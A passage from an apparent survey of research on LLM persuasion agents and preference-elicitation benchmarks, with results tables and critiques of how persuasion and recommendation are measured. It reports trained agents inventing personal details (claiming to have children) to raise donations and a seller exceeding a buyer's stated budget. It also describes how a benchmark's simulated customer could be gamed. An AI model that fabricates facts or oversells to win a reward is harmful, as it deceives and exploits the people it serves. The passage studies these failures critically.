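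In the third task, Car Dealer, the agent has to sell a car, preferably at a high price. One type of buyer wants discounts, another wants features and a third is impatient. Abdulhai and colleagues designed the sellers in the data so that each sells well to one type and often fails with the others. A model trained on all the sellers should therefore learn to identify the buyer's type.

The buyers sometimes behave strangely, though. In one generated conversation, a buyer with a budget of $10,000 objects four times to a price of $15,000. The seller repeats the price each time, and the buyer finally pays it. This is a successful sale, but a model trained on it would learn to ignore the customer's budget. One of the trained models later sold a $75,000 car to a simulated buyer who had given $70,000 as the limit.

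The scores below run from 0 to 100, where 50 is the average score of the training conversations. Abdulhai and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 and also gave GPT-4 a few examples without training it further.

| Method | 20 Questions | Guess My City | Car Dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best conversations | 77 | 48 | 55 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, as in Hong and colleagues' travel and teaching agents | 83 | 75 | 46 |
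| A simpler offline method | 87 | 88 | 57 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 96 | 92 | 54 |

Reinforcement learning beat imitation at both guessing games. But the algorithm that Hong and colleagues used did worse than imitation at selling cars, and the simpler method, which predicts the total reward that followed each remark in the data, was barely better.

GPT-4 won both guessing games without special training. Hong and colleagues had argued that language models should generate training data instead of serving as agents. That conclusion was reasonable for GPT-3.5 but already doubtful for GPT-4. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had an advantage because the closely related GPT-3.5 had generated the original data for these games.

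### Improving a conversation after the fact

In 2024, Hong and colleagues studied persuasion using the PersuasionForGood dataset. They started from the idea that once a conversation is over, it is easier to see what the persuader should have said.

They had GPT-3.5 read each finished conversation and suggest three remarks the persuader could have improved. A program replaced one of these remarks and deleted the rest of the conversation. Another version of GPT-3.5, with extra training on 100 of the human conversations, then wrote a new ending, and GPT-3.5 read the result and recorded the donation. The extra training mattered because ordinary language models made the donors too agreeable. To get tougher donors, the researchers also trained a version on the quarter of conversations that had raised the least. They expanded the collection to five times its original size and used it to train a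 model with 7 billion parameters, again by offline reinforcement learning.

Some of the improvements GPT-3.5 suggested contained invented details. Where a persuader had spoken generally about children in war zones, it suggested mentioning a Syrian boy named Ahmad who could go to school thanks to donors. The trained agent also made things up. When one user said they had their own children to worry about, it replied, "I have children of my own." The reward was only the amount donated, so nothing in the training discouraged such inventions.

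Hong and colleagues then compared six persuaders by testing them on 15 people and on simulated persuadees. Everyone could donate up to $2 and keep the rest. The table shows average donations, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Persuader | People | Simulated persuadees |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, choosing from a list of strategies before each reply (ProCoT) | $0.51 (0.40) | $0.40 (0.22) |
| GPT-3.5, simulating possible replies before choosing a strategy (GDP-Zero) | $0.42 (0.45) | $0.35 (0.18) |
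| Imitation of the best human conversations | $0.31 (0.45) | $0.42 (0.15) |
| Imitation of the best conversations after rewriting | $0.35 (0.52) | $0.51 (0.24) |
| Reinforcement learning on conversations written from scratch | $0.52 (0.62) | $0.64 (0.21) |
| Reinforcement learning on rewritten and original conversations | $0.57 (0.75) | $0.85 (0.27) |

The new method raised the most money with both simulated persuadees and people. It raised more than twice as much as ProCoT, a well-known way of prompting a model to plan its replies, when the persuadees were simulated, but only 6 cents more when they were people.

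### How many conversations it takes to detect six cents

Each of the 15 people talked with each persuader three times, which makes 45 conversations per persuader. If they were all independent, the standard error of the difference between the new method and ProCoT would be

√(0.75²/45 + 0.40²/45) ≈ $0.13

This is twice the difference. The 95 percent interval runs from about −$0.19 to $0.31, so the new method might be considerably better than ProCoT or somewhat worse.

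Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5 percent significance level. The number of conversations this takes for each persuader is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75² + 0.40²) / 0.06² ≈ 1,600

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. The study would have needed to be about 35 times as large. Later donation experiments involved far more people.

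The real uncertainty could be larger or smaller than this. Three conversations with one person provide less information than conversations with three different people, since someone who dislikes charities will probably refuse every time. But everyone talked with all of the persuaders, so comparing each person's donations across two persuaders would remove some of the noise. The published averages don't allow this calculation. The paper also reports nine conversations per person, which doesn't fit three with each of six persuaders. If nine is correct, there were only about 22 conversations per persuader and the standard error rises to $0.18.

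The simulated result is much more precise. With 400 conversations per persuader, the standard error of the 45-cent difference is less than 2 cents. But this precision applies only to the characters GPT-3.5 played. The 45-cent advantage is well outside the interval for people, so the simulation probably exaggerated how much the method would help with this group.

Hong and colleagues explain the gap by the choice of characters, since half of the simulated persuadees were unfriendly or skeptical. They argue that their agent is especially good with skeptics because it tries to address their reason for refusing. That may be true, but 15 people are too few to check it. The other persuaders also ranked differently in the simulation. Both versions of GPT-3.5 raised more than both imitators when persuading people, but less than both when persuading simulated persuadees.

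A second experiment, on emotional support, provides somewhat better evidence for the method. Fifteen people discussed a problem such as stress at work and rated their negative feelings before and after on a five-point scale. The ratings fell by 1.7 points with the new agent and by 1.2 with a prompted GPT-3.5. With 45 conversations with each agent, the standard error of this difference is about 0.17, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the participants picked their problems from an existing dataset and may not have been upset about them, which makes the ratings hard to interpret.

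### Penalizing broken promises

By 2025, some researchers were training models, including CollabLLM and Cheng and You's persuader, in live exchanges with simulated users instead of on a fixed collection of conversations. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) uses simulation to train an agent to persuade people to donate. The agent estimates the persuadee's personality at every turn, and its reward combines the intention to donate, the donation itself and whether the persuadee changes their mind.

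The last part of the reward addresses the broken promises that Wang and colleagues found in 2019. In the 2026 experiments, it reduced the number of persuadees who backed out after agreeing. But those persuadees were simulated, so they didn't have to give up any pay to keep a promise. The method has not yet been tested with real users.

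## Persuasion benchmarks with simulated persuadees

A simulated persuadee has no money to donate and no opinions outside the conversation, so benchmark designers have to define what counts as persuading it. They write a scenario and a goal, such as getting a skeptical villager to support an eco-tourism project. They also write a persona, usually a list of the persuadee's beliefs and wants, and hide it from the persuader. The two models then talk until the persuader succeeds or reaches a turn limit, which is between three and ten in the benchmarks below. A rule or an LLM judge decides whether the persuader succeeded. These design choices can affect the score more than the persuader's method does.

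### Where the scenarios come from

The eco-tourism scenario comes from DailyPersuasion, a collection of about 76,000 conversations in 13,000 scenarios. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Persuading across Diverse Domains*, had GPT-4 write all of it because real participants are hard to find for most situations. Researchers can ask almost anyone for a donation, but to study how a father persuades his rebellious daughter to avoid conflicts at school, they would have to recruit families in that situation.

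When Jin and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-4 play each role, it sometimes responded that it was an AI and did not have conflicts with others, so they had it write each conversation as a third-person story instead. Annotators found 96 percent of a sample of these stories natural, compared with 84 percent of the role-played conversations.

When one model writes both sides of a conversation, what one character says can depend on the other's private thoughts. *Persuasion Should be Double-Blind* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who likes popular attractions but suddenly complains about crowds, because the persuader secretly plans to recommend somewhere quieter. The paper's own dataset, CToMPersu, contains 6,275 conversations based on scenarios from DailyPersuasion, but separate models play the two sides. Each persona has beliefs and desires that the persuader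 must work out. For instance, to get someone to go to the post office, a persuader has to make sure that they believe it is open and that they want to send a letter, but changing either one is enough to keep them at home.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check whether persuadees seemed to know the persuader's plans. The conversations passed this check 96 percent of the time in CToMPersu and 79 percent in DailyPersuasion, compared with 98 percent for the human conversations in PersuasionForGood. The separation in CToMPersu is incomplete, though, because during data generation a third model that could see the persona corrected the persuader's wrong guesses. Persuaders tested on the 525 scenarios set aside for evaluation don't get these corrections.

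### What counts as persuading a simulation

Jin and colleagues used DailyPersuasion to train a persuader, and had ChatGPT compare its individual replies with GPT-4's. The new persuader won 60 percent of the time, but the comparison didn't measure whether the persuadee changed its mind. On the five-point scale for LLM judges in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), a persuader can likewise earn the middle rating without convincing anyone, by offering reasoned arguments, responding to concerns and being flexible.

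*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) instead has the persuader argue for a false answer to a factual question, and counts the attempt as a success if the listener then gives that answer. This leaves little room for dispute about whether the persuasion worked, but it works only for questions with short answers.

Researchers have used several definitions of success in persuading people to donate. Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, note that one earlier study counted any positive response as success and another added up scores over time. Nozue and colleagues required an explicit intention to donate. After each turn, a model assessed the persuadee's intention ten times, and the persuader succeeded only if most of the assessments were "donate."

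In their results, success also depended heavily on the persuadees' initial attitudes. A GPT-4o persuader with no list of strategies succeeded with 96 percent of the persuadees who were very keen to donate, but with only 8 percent of those who were firmly against it. When the researchers gave it descriptions of 31 strategies, the figures rose to 100 and 50 percent. A benchmark containing only persuadees who were already keen to donate would therefore show almost no difference between the two persuaders.

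### A thousand people with reasons

Zhuang and colleagues published the benchmark *A Thousand Faces* in October 2026. It has 1,000 personas on 200 topics, such as health misinformation and public spending. For each topic, LLM agents collected fact-checks and official announcements, then wrote five personas who disagree with the facts for different reasons. Another agent reviewed the results.

The personas have experiences as well as beliefs. Suppose two personas find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, while the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. Offering a better tent might persuade the first, but the second needs to hear that someone else will organize the trip.

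One of the personas, Fiona Blake, believes that Britain spent £60 million on asylum support, when the official figure is £4 billion. She has learned from her walking group's accounts to tell actual receipts from illustrative sums, so in all three runs she asked whether the £4 billion was a reported figure or an estimate scaled up from the cost per taxpayer. When the model received only her beliefs and desires, it reacted differently in every run.

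To test the effect of these histories more broadly, Zhuang and colleagues compared the full personas with versions reduced to a name, a role and an opinion. In six-turn conversations, the full personas used an average of 4.1 of their own reasons to evaluate arguments, compared with 2.1 for the reduced ones. The persona description also supported 85 percent of what they said about themselves, compared with 63 percent for the reduced ones. Part of this second difference is automatic, because a longer description can support more statements. But three graduate students who didn't know which benchmark they were reading also found personal reasons easier to identify in these conversations (6.6 out of 7) than in CToMPersu's (5.9).

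The judge chooses among seven labels, including conditional acceptance and willingness to consider, and only acceptance with no unmet condition counts as success. The persuadee may also have to commit to correcting the false claim the next time it comes up. In one conversation about a fake CNBC headline, a persona called Arlene ends by saying, "We're good, then." The judge correctly labels this a rejection, because Arlene still thinks the headline may have existed and has agreed only to mention that CNBC denies it.

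DeepSeek wrote all the persuader's messages, using three methods:

- **Direct** simply writes the next message.
- **Meta** infers the persuadee's beliefs and desires, plans several strategies and then writes.
- **Strategic**, adapted from Cheng and You, estimates the persuadee's support on a seven-point scale and updates the estimate after every reply.

Zhuang and colleagues ran the same methods on CToMPersu, DailyPersuasion and 99 cases from *INSPIRED* (2020), a collection of human conversations about movie recommendations. Persuaders had up to seven rounds. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

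| Persuadee and judge | A Thousand Faces: Direct | A Thousand Faces: Meta | A Thousand Faces: Strategic | CToMPersu: Strategic | DailyPersuasion: Strategic | INSPIRED: Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 20 | 22 | 37 | 92 | 89 | 100 |
| GPT-5 nano | 25 | 35 | 49 | 89 | 89 | 82 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 5 | 6 | 10 | 81 | 86 | 88 |

With DeepSeek as persuadee, the best method succeeded 37 percent of the time on the new benchmark and 89 to 100 percent of the time on the other three. The personal histories may explain part of this gap, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. The new personas include instructions to scrutinize challenges using their strongest existing reasons, while those from CToMPersu and DailyPersuasion include only permission to resist. On the other three benchmarks, the persuadee must also state a final attitude in the last round, which may push some persuadees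 into agreeing. The goals and the judges' instructions differ as well. Zhuang and colleagues did not measure how often persuaders succeed with the reduced personas, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the histories.

### One persuader, three success rates

The Strategic column for A Thousand Faces contains the most important result for measurement. The persuader, method and personas are the same in each row, but the success rate is 37, 49 or 10 percent depending on which model plays the persuadee and judges the outcome. Replacing Qwen with GPT-5 nano in that role adds 39 points, whereas replacing the simplest method with the best one adds at most 24.

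The persuadee and the judge change together in this experiment, so it can't show which of them is responsible for the difference in success rates. Zhuang and colleagues ran a separate test with DeepSeek as the only judge. They saved three persuasive messages for each persona and had different models reply to them. DeepSeek accepted 8.8 percent of the time, GPT-5 nano 2.9 percent and Gemma, a Google model, 2.1 percent. GPT-5 nano was harder to persuade than DeepSeek in this test, although persuaders succeeded with it more often in the main experiment. It may be a more lenient judge than DeepSeek, and it may also be easier to persuade when a persuader has seven rounds to respond to its objections.

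The models also disagreed about which messages were convincing. DeepSeek and GPT-5 nano gave the same verdict 89.4 percent of the time, but since both nearly always refused, they would have agreed 88.8 percent of the time by chance. These figures imply that when GPT-5 nano accepted a message, DeepSeek accepted it only about 20 percent of the time. GPT-5 nano was no more consistent with itself. When it accepted a message in one run, it accepted the same message in another only about 18 percent of the time.

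The averages are much more stable than the individual replies. DeepSeek's acceptance rate stayed between 8.7 and 9.0 percent in all three repetitions. But in the main experiment, 56 percent of the DeepSeek personas that faced the Strategic method were persuaded in some runs and not in others. This figure would be about 70 percent if every conversation had the same 37 percent chance of success, so the persona makes some difference. Still, a single conversation is weak evidence of which argument suits which person.

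The benchmark is more reliable for comparing methods. Strategic succeeded about twice as often as Direct with all three models, even though the success rates themselves were very different. This ratio is therefore a safer conclusion than any of the percentages, at least for simulated persuadees and messages written by DeepSeek.

Other research suggests that the persuadee deserves as much attention as the persuader. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models varied far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. If designers replace an old persuadee with a newer model, scores may fall even though the persuaders are no worse.

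### One model as client and judge

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, June 2026) compared ten models as persuaders. The benchmark has 500 debates based on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, 90 requests for psychological help and 100 everyday requests to a busy friend. DeepSeek-v3.2 plays the other person, called the client, for three rounds. The same model then rates the conversation from 1 to 9 for its general quality, for how well the persuader personalized its messages, and for its effect on the client.

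The average effect ranged from 4.05 for Qwen3-8B, a small model, to 5.79 for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced. Han and colleagues conclude that language models still struggle to persuade realistic clients. But in the debates, a 5 means that the client has changed their attitude and is leaning toward the persuader's view, with some reservations, while a 9 requires complete acceptance. GPT-5.1 scored 6.12 in the debates, which most human debaters would be happy with after three exchanges.

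The scores mean different things in the other scenarios. In the psychological consultations, even a 1 can mean that the client finds the advice reasonable and has decided to try it, while in the everyday requests it means that the friend is not very willing to help. An average over all three scenarios therefore has no clear meaning beyond ranking the models.

How hard simulated persuadees are to persuade also depends partly on their instructions. Han and colleagues found language models too easy to influence, so they instructed every client in the debates to hold its positions firmly and not accept other views easily. Nozue and colleagues had tried instructing their persuadees to resist, but gave up because the replies became biased and repetitive.

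Effect had a correlation of 0.75 with quality and 0.77 with personalization. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Han and colleagues take this as a sign that persuaders mainly need to understand their clients better. However, the calculation uses only 30 points, one for each model in each scenario, which is too few for a difference of 0.02 to matter. The same judge also gives all three ratings at once, so a client's enthusiasm at the end could raise the ratings for quality and personalization too.

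A second experiment provides better evidence for personalization. When the persuaders could read the client's profile, their effect scores rose by an average of 18 percent. DeepSeek-v3.2's average score rose from 4.47 to 5.30 with the client's own profile but only to 4.56 with someone else's, so most of the improvement came from accurate information about the client.

DeepSeek-v3.2 is the client, the judge and one of the ten persuaders, so it might favor itself. It came eighth, so any favoritism was not enough to put it near the top. A more serious problem is that the client and the judge share weaknesses. If DeepSeek-v3.2 responds favorably to precise-sounding statistics, they could raise both measured quality and measured effect even if real people ignored them.

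The judge seems good at recognizing a change of mind. Han and colleagues tested it on human conversations from ChangeMyView, where posters mark the replies that changed their view. In random pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful conversation, the judge gave the successful one a higher effect score 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This fell to 67 percent when the simulated client wrote the poster's final reply, so the client is probably a bigger source of error than the judge.

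To separate the two roles, researchers could pair every persuadee model with every judge model. With three of each, they would need nine versions of the benchmark. The results would show whether a high score came from a persuadee that was too easily persuaded or a judge that scored too generously. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* describes a different approach, in which a separate probability model updates the persuadee's beliefs after each message and the language model then puts the reply into words.

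### Whether harder means more valid

Simulated persuadees save a great deal of money. Zhuang and colleagues ran 58,023 conversations to compare benchmarks. *INSPIRED* paid each participant up to $2.50, so hiring a human persuadee for each conversation could cost about $145,000. By contrast, the most expensive persuader that Nozue and colleagues tested cost half a cent per turn. Researchers can also repeat the whole experiment, and it doesn't leave anyone with a false belief.

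Zhuang et al. and Han et al. both present low scores as a sign that their benchmarks are demanding. A demanding benchmark leaves more room to tell persuaders apart than an easy one. With DeepSeek as the persuadee, for example, the simplest method succeeded in 99 percent of the INSPIRED cases, so a better method could hardly score higher.

But lower scores aren't necessarily more realistic. In the original *INSPIRED* conversations, only 12 of 1,001 people rejected the recommended movie trailer, which is unsurprising since they were being paid and a trailer takes only a few minutes to watch. The DeepSeek persuadees, who accepted almost every time, were closer to this than the GPT-5 nano persuadees, who refused about a fifth of the time or more. The comparison is rough, because the human recommenders could suggest any movie, while the simulated recommenders had to promote a particular one. Still,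 making these simulated persuadees more stubborn would probably make the benchmark less accurate.

Even a realistic acceptance rate would not measure whether a recommendation suits the person. Only 53 percent of the people in *INSPIRED* accepted a trailer and then gave it four or five stars. Another 12 percent accepted one, didn't finish watching it and said they weren't interested.

Nobody has measured how many real people with the mistaken beliefs in *A Thousand Faces* would give them up after seven messages, but success rates of 10, 37 and 49 percent can't all be close to the human rate. The difference could matter a great deal in a safety test, because a developer checking whether a model is dangerously persuasive would find it about five times as persuasive if GPT-5 nano, rather than Qwen, served as both persuadee and judge.

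## Preference elicitation: benchmarks and the meaning of an accepted recommendation

People can accept a recommendation that doesn't suit them, so researchers have several other ways to score preference elicitation, and which agent looks better can depend on the measure they choose.

Suppose ten customers want a tent. Each has four wishes, such as a low weight or a second door, and for each customer exactly one tent in the shop meets all four. Agent A asks nothing. It lists five tents and praises the first, an expensive model that suits only one customer. All ten buy a tent. Three get the right one, two of them by choosing it from further down the list. The other seven buy the expensive tent, which is worth 40 percent as much to them as the right one, even though the list included the right tent for five of them.

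Agent B asks about three of the four wishes and then recommends a single tent. Six customers buy the right tent, two buy a close match worth 80 percent as much, and two buy nothing.

| Measure | Agent A (lists and praises) | Agent B (asks first) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance: the customer says yes to something | 100% | 80% |
| One-shot success: the first item recommended is the right one | 10% | 60% |
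| Success within the turn limit: the right item comes up before the conversation ends | 80% | 60% |
| Match to the hidden profile: share of the customer's wishes that the agent has found out | 0% | 75% |
| Decision quality: value of the outcome, compared with the best available | 58% | 76% |

Agent A wins on acceptance and on success within the turn limit, while Agent B wins on everything else.

A long list raises acceptance because the customer has more chances to say yes. If a customer has an independent 30 percent chance of accepting each tent, recommending five raises the probability of a sale to 83 percent, even if the agent knows nothing about the customer. Measuring one-shot success removes this advantage.

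Overselling works on customers who are close to buying but not convinced. They have weaker reasons to buy than customers who needed no persuasion, so the extra sales tend to be poor fits. In the earlier sales example, the seller's favorite test doubled purchases this way, without any lies.

Scoring a model on how closely it reconstructs a user's hidden profile avoids both problems, but a model could score well and still recommend badly. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, took profiles of people's movie tastes, deleted one fact at a time and trained a model to ask the question that would recover it. To test the model, they had a simulated user answer from the full profile, or say "I don't know," and compared the reconstructed profile with the original.

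### Closing nearly every deal

Acceptance is almost useless as a measure in *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), a benchmark in which a language model sells a set of options for a Mercedes sedan. The model is given the options' list price and cost, and the buyer's age group, income group and reason for driving, but not what the buyer would pay. The buyer is a set of formulas instead of a language model. It accepts any price up to a hidden limit, and otherwise rejects the offer, makes a counteroffer or walks away. The seller has five rounds, and a lost sale counts as zero profit.

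| Seller | Deals closed | Average profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 |
| Random offers | 58% | $6,572 |
| Simple rule: start at 2.2 times the list price and come down slowly | 73% | $14,774 |

The language models nearly always closed the deal in the first round. When Lei gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a more detailed task description, it closed even more deals, but its average profit fell to $4,143. The models apparently chose prices that buyers were almost certain to accept and didn't use the remaining rounds to find out who would pay more.

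Profit doesn't measure fit either. If the benchmark picks options with equal probability, the average set has a list price of about $13,700, and the benchmark sets the seller's cost at half of that. DeepSeek's profit of $6,816 per completed sale therefore implies that it charged roughly the list price. The simple rule made $20,328 per sale, which implies about twice the list price. It can charge that much because these buyers can't go to another dealer. Buyers were better off with the language models, which sold to more of them and charged less. A benchmark that scored buyers' welfare, which Lei leaves out of scope, would reverse the ranking.

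### Scoring the decision

In 2023, Lin and colleagues proposed scoring the final decision by how good it is for the user. They argued that a success rate is too coarse, because it treats a barely adequate plan and an excellent one the same. Their score for planning an itinerary is

(value of the chosen plan − value of the worst plan) / (value of the best plan − value of the worst plan)

If the possible plans are worth between 1 and 9 points and the user accepts one worth 7, the score is 6/8, or 0.75.

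Itinerary planning is one of three tasks in their study. In another, two partners match eight reviewers with eight papers, but each partner sees only about 40 percent of the information on who suits which paper. In the third, an assistant books flights for two travelers who want to arrive at about the same time and can communicate only through the assistant.

Pairs of people scored about 90 percent of the maximum on the first two tasks and nearly 100 percent on the third. Lin and colleagues then had GPT-3 replace the human assistant in 77 conversations with 13 people. These conversations were longer and scored lower. GPT-3 sometimes kept making similar proposals. Participants were told to accept the best one they could get when this happened, so these conversations would have counted as successes if the measure had been acceptance rate.

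Poor questions were only part of the problem. Lin and colleagues also gave GPT-3 human conversations that were complete except for the final proposal, and its itineraries scored well below the human ones. GPT-3 is obsolete, and newer models are much better at this kind of calculation, but the test is still a good way to separate the ability to find out what someone wants from the ability to act on it.

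The researchers had to assign preferences to the participants in order to calculate the best possible plan. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) instead studied people's own opinions. Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some answered questions from GPT-4, while others wrote a description of their views or, for articles, labeled examples. Everyone then judged new cases, such as 16 articles or 28 situations involving bread. GPT-4 tried to predict these judgments from each person's earlier answers, description or labels.

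The score is the probability that GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. Li and colleagues measured the improvement in this score after every minute, so a method that raised the score early did better than one that reached the same score only at the end.

Open-ended questions, such as what hobbies someone has and why they enjoy them, led to significantly better predictions about articles and email addresses than the alternatives did. For bread, they did about as well as written descriptions. But for email addresses, only one of GPT-4's approaches, inventing addresses for people to judge, was significantly better than asking nothing. People generally found answering GPT-4 no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

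This study measures something close to fit without relying on acceptance. Nobody received a recommendation, so GPT-4 had nothing to gain from being pushy.

### Users who can answer every question

Most benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 use simulated users. A typical simulated user has a fixed hidden profile and truthfully answers any question about it.

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play users with up to three hidden preferences. One user wants restaurant recommendations for Mumbai and avoids spicy food. The assistant can ask one question per turn for up to ten turns. After each turn, it also writes a complete answer to the request, which GPT-4o, acting as judge, checks against the hidden preferences. The conversation ends as soon as an answer satisfies them all, so the test measures success within a turn limit. Across this task,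 a guessing game and a text summarization task, success rates ranged from 32 to 98 percent, depending on the topic and the number of preferences. The assistants were small models from 2023 and 2024, so these figures don't reflect what current models can do.

The Mumbai conversations show a weakness of this design. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B didn't ask until its fifth, because it was following up on the user's interest in the cuisine of Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai. GPT-4o had made up that interest while answering a question as the user. It wasn't in the hidden profile, so the judge had no reason to check whether the recommendations reflected it. The test therefore penalized Qwen for asking about something the user had said.

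In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) prevent such inventions by restricting what the simulated user can say. Their tasks are ambiguous requests, such as a question about senior employees, where "senior" could refer to age, rank or date of joining. The user has a short list of clarifications and reveals one if the assistant asks about it or gets it wrong. If the assistant asks anything else, the user tells it to use its best judgment. The researchers say they aren't trying to imitate real people.

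They count wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions, and report the share of "clean" conversations, which contain none of these. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 on ambiguous factual questions.

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Accuracy | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice about ambiguity | 63% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 32% |
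| Ask whenever a request is ambiguous | 60% | 0.28 | 1.83 | 25% |
| Advice based on mistakes in earlier conversations | 65% | 0.68 | 0.15 | 39% |

Telling the model to ask reduced its wrong assumptions by about two-thirds but made it repeat itself. Accuracy hardly changed, probably because the simulated user corrects every wrong assumption, so a model that guesses and waits for a correction usually ends up with the right answer. A real person who hasn't thought about what "senior" means might accept the wrong list.

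A fixed profile is realistic when people can see exactly what they want. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied people trying to reproduce a photograph with an image generator. The researchers trained a small model by hiding details from long descriptions of photographs and rewarding it for recovering them. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 78 percent of the details after training, up from 28 percent before. Without questions, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after, so the training had improved its questions and not its guesses.

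The researchers then tested the model with 76 people, who could stop answering at any time. The trained model helped them match the photograph more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. This is good evidence that training with simulated users can help real users, but shoppers rarely have a photograph of what they want.

### Customers who don't know what they want yet

Someone buying hiking boots for the first time can state a size and a budget but may never have heard of lug depth, which is how deep the tread on the sole is. There is little point in asking about it before explaining that it affects where the boots are safe to wear. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, created a benchmark called CoShop for customers like this. They use a distinction from economics between three kinds of product features:

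- search features, such as size, which people can state as soon as someone asks
- experience features, which people can judge only once they have seen examples
- credence features, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, which people can judge only after an explanation

CoShop's simulated customers start with preferences about a few search features. The agent can elicit preferences by question alone only for search features. Customers form a preference about an experience feature when the agent shows an example and mentions the feature, and about a credence feature when the agent explains it.

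To check whether people behave like this, the researchers asked 25 participants, recruited by word of mouth, about ten features of a sweater. For each feature, participants could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help at least once, and 11 asked for both examples and explanations. Participants stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples and 75 percent after reading an explanation.

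These results support the claim that questions alone aren't enough. They are weaker evidence that the examples and explanations worked, because no comparison group had a second chance to answer without help. Some participants might have formed a preference just by thinking longer.

CoShop has 300 simulated customers, modeled on real people's purchases at the clothing chain H&M and their ratings of movies and books. Each customer's "right" item is the last one the real person bought or, for movies and books, rated at least four stars out of five. The agent talks with the customer for up to five turns, searches a catalog of about 27,000 to 39,000 items, and writes a report with five recommendations. The customer, played by the model gpt-oss-120b, then picks one, using only the preferences formed by that point.

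Saracay and colleagues score the agent and customer as a team, which succeeds only if the right item is in the report and the customer picks it. In the tent example, Agent A would get no credit for the five customers who had the right tent on their list but bought another.

| Team accuracy | Clothes | Movies | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
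| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

No model did better than 56 percent in any category. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received all the customer's preferences in advance, it found the right item 94.3 percent of the time, but its average team accuracy after a conversation was 27.6 percent. It could search well enough, so the problem was what it and the customer had learned from the conversation.

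Part of this drop would occur even with customers who know exactly what they want. GPT-5.2 averaged 57 percent when a simple question could reveal every preference, and 28 percent with the mix of search, experience and credence features.

The agents almost never explained anything. The median number of explanations was zero for all five models, even though their instructions summarized the three kinds of features. But explanations alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because credence features account for only about 10 percent of customers' preferences for movies and 15 percent for books, and even the best agent missed about 60 percent of preferences in these categories. Good examples could have revealed most of the missed preferences.

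The agents showed examples but tended to describe them in terms of what the customer had already mentioned. Some also ended the conversation too early. GPT-5.2 stopped after two turns in 37 percent of its conversations, whereas GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, typically used all five turns and had the best average score.

### What a wrong answer means in CoShop

Saracay and colleagues also tried replacing the agents' descriptions of examples with complete lists of features, and GPT-4.1 mini's average accuracy rose from 36 to 46 percent. This confirms that incomplete descriptions were part of the problem, but it also suggests an easy way to cheat. The simulated customer forms a preference after a single mention and never forgets it. As with the long list of tents, an agent can therefore do well by listing dozens of features for every sweater, though a person would stop reading.

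The low scores are also hard to interpret because only one item counts as right. Someone who bought a black crew-neck sweater might have been equally happy with a different one, and a catalog of 37,570 items probably has several. The original purchase could also have been a gift or a mistake. An accuracy of 56 percent therefore doesn't mean 44 percent of customers would be unhappy. A graded score like the one Lin and colleagues used would be fairer, but it would require knowing how much people would have liked things they never bought.

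Another weakness is that CoShop infers which features need explaining from each person's past purchases and the catalog, rather than asking people. It treats a feature as a search feature if the person chose it unusually often, and as a credence feature if it is rare in the catalog or the person chose it unusually rarely. As a result, the author's name is a credence feature for all 100 readers, although a reader can have a favorite author without needing an explanation. For clothes, price is a credence feature for 26 of the 100 customers and a search feature for only 14.

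Finally, gpt-oss-120b identifies which features the agent's messages refer to, and it is correct for 94 percent of items but only 74 percent of questions. If an agent asks a sensible question about the collar and the program records a different feature, the customer may never form a preference about the collar. These errors probably affect agents that rely on questions more than agents that show examples. The researchers tried to avoid the errors by making agents name features in a fixed format, but the agents then did much worse because they invented feature names that weren't in the catalog.

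The comparison between GPT-5.2's 57 and 28 percent is more reliable than either number alone, because both settings use the same target items and the same error-prone program. It suggests that agents do much worse when questions aren't enough, although the size of the gap depends on the doubtful classification of features.

### Preferences that bend or appear late

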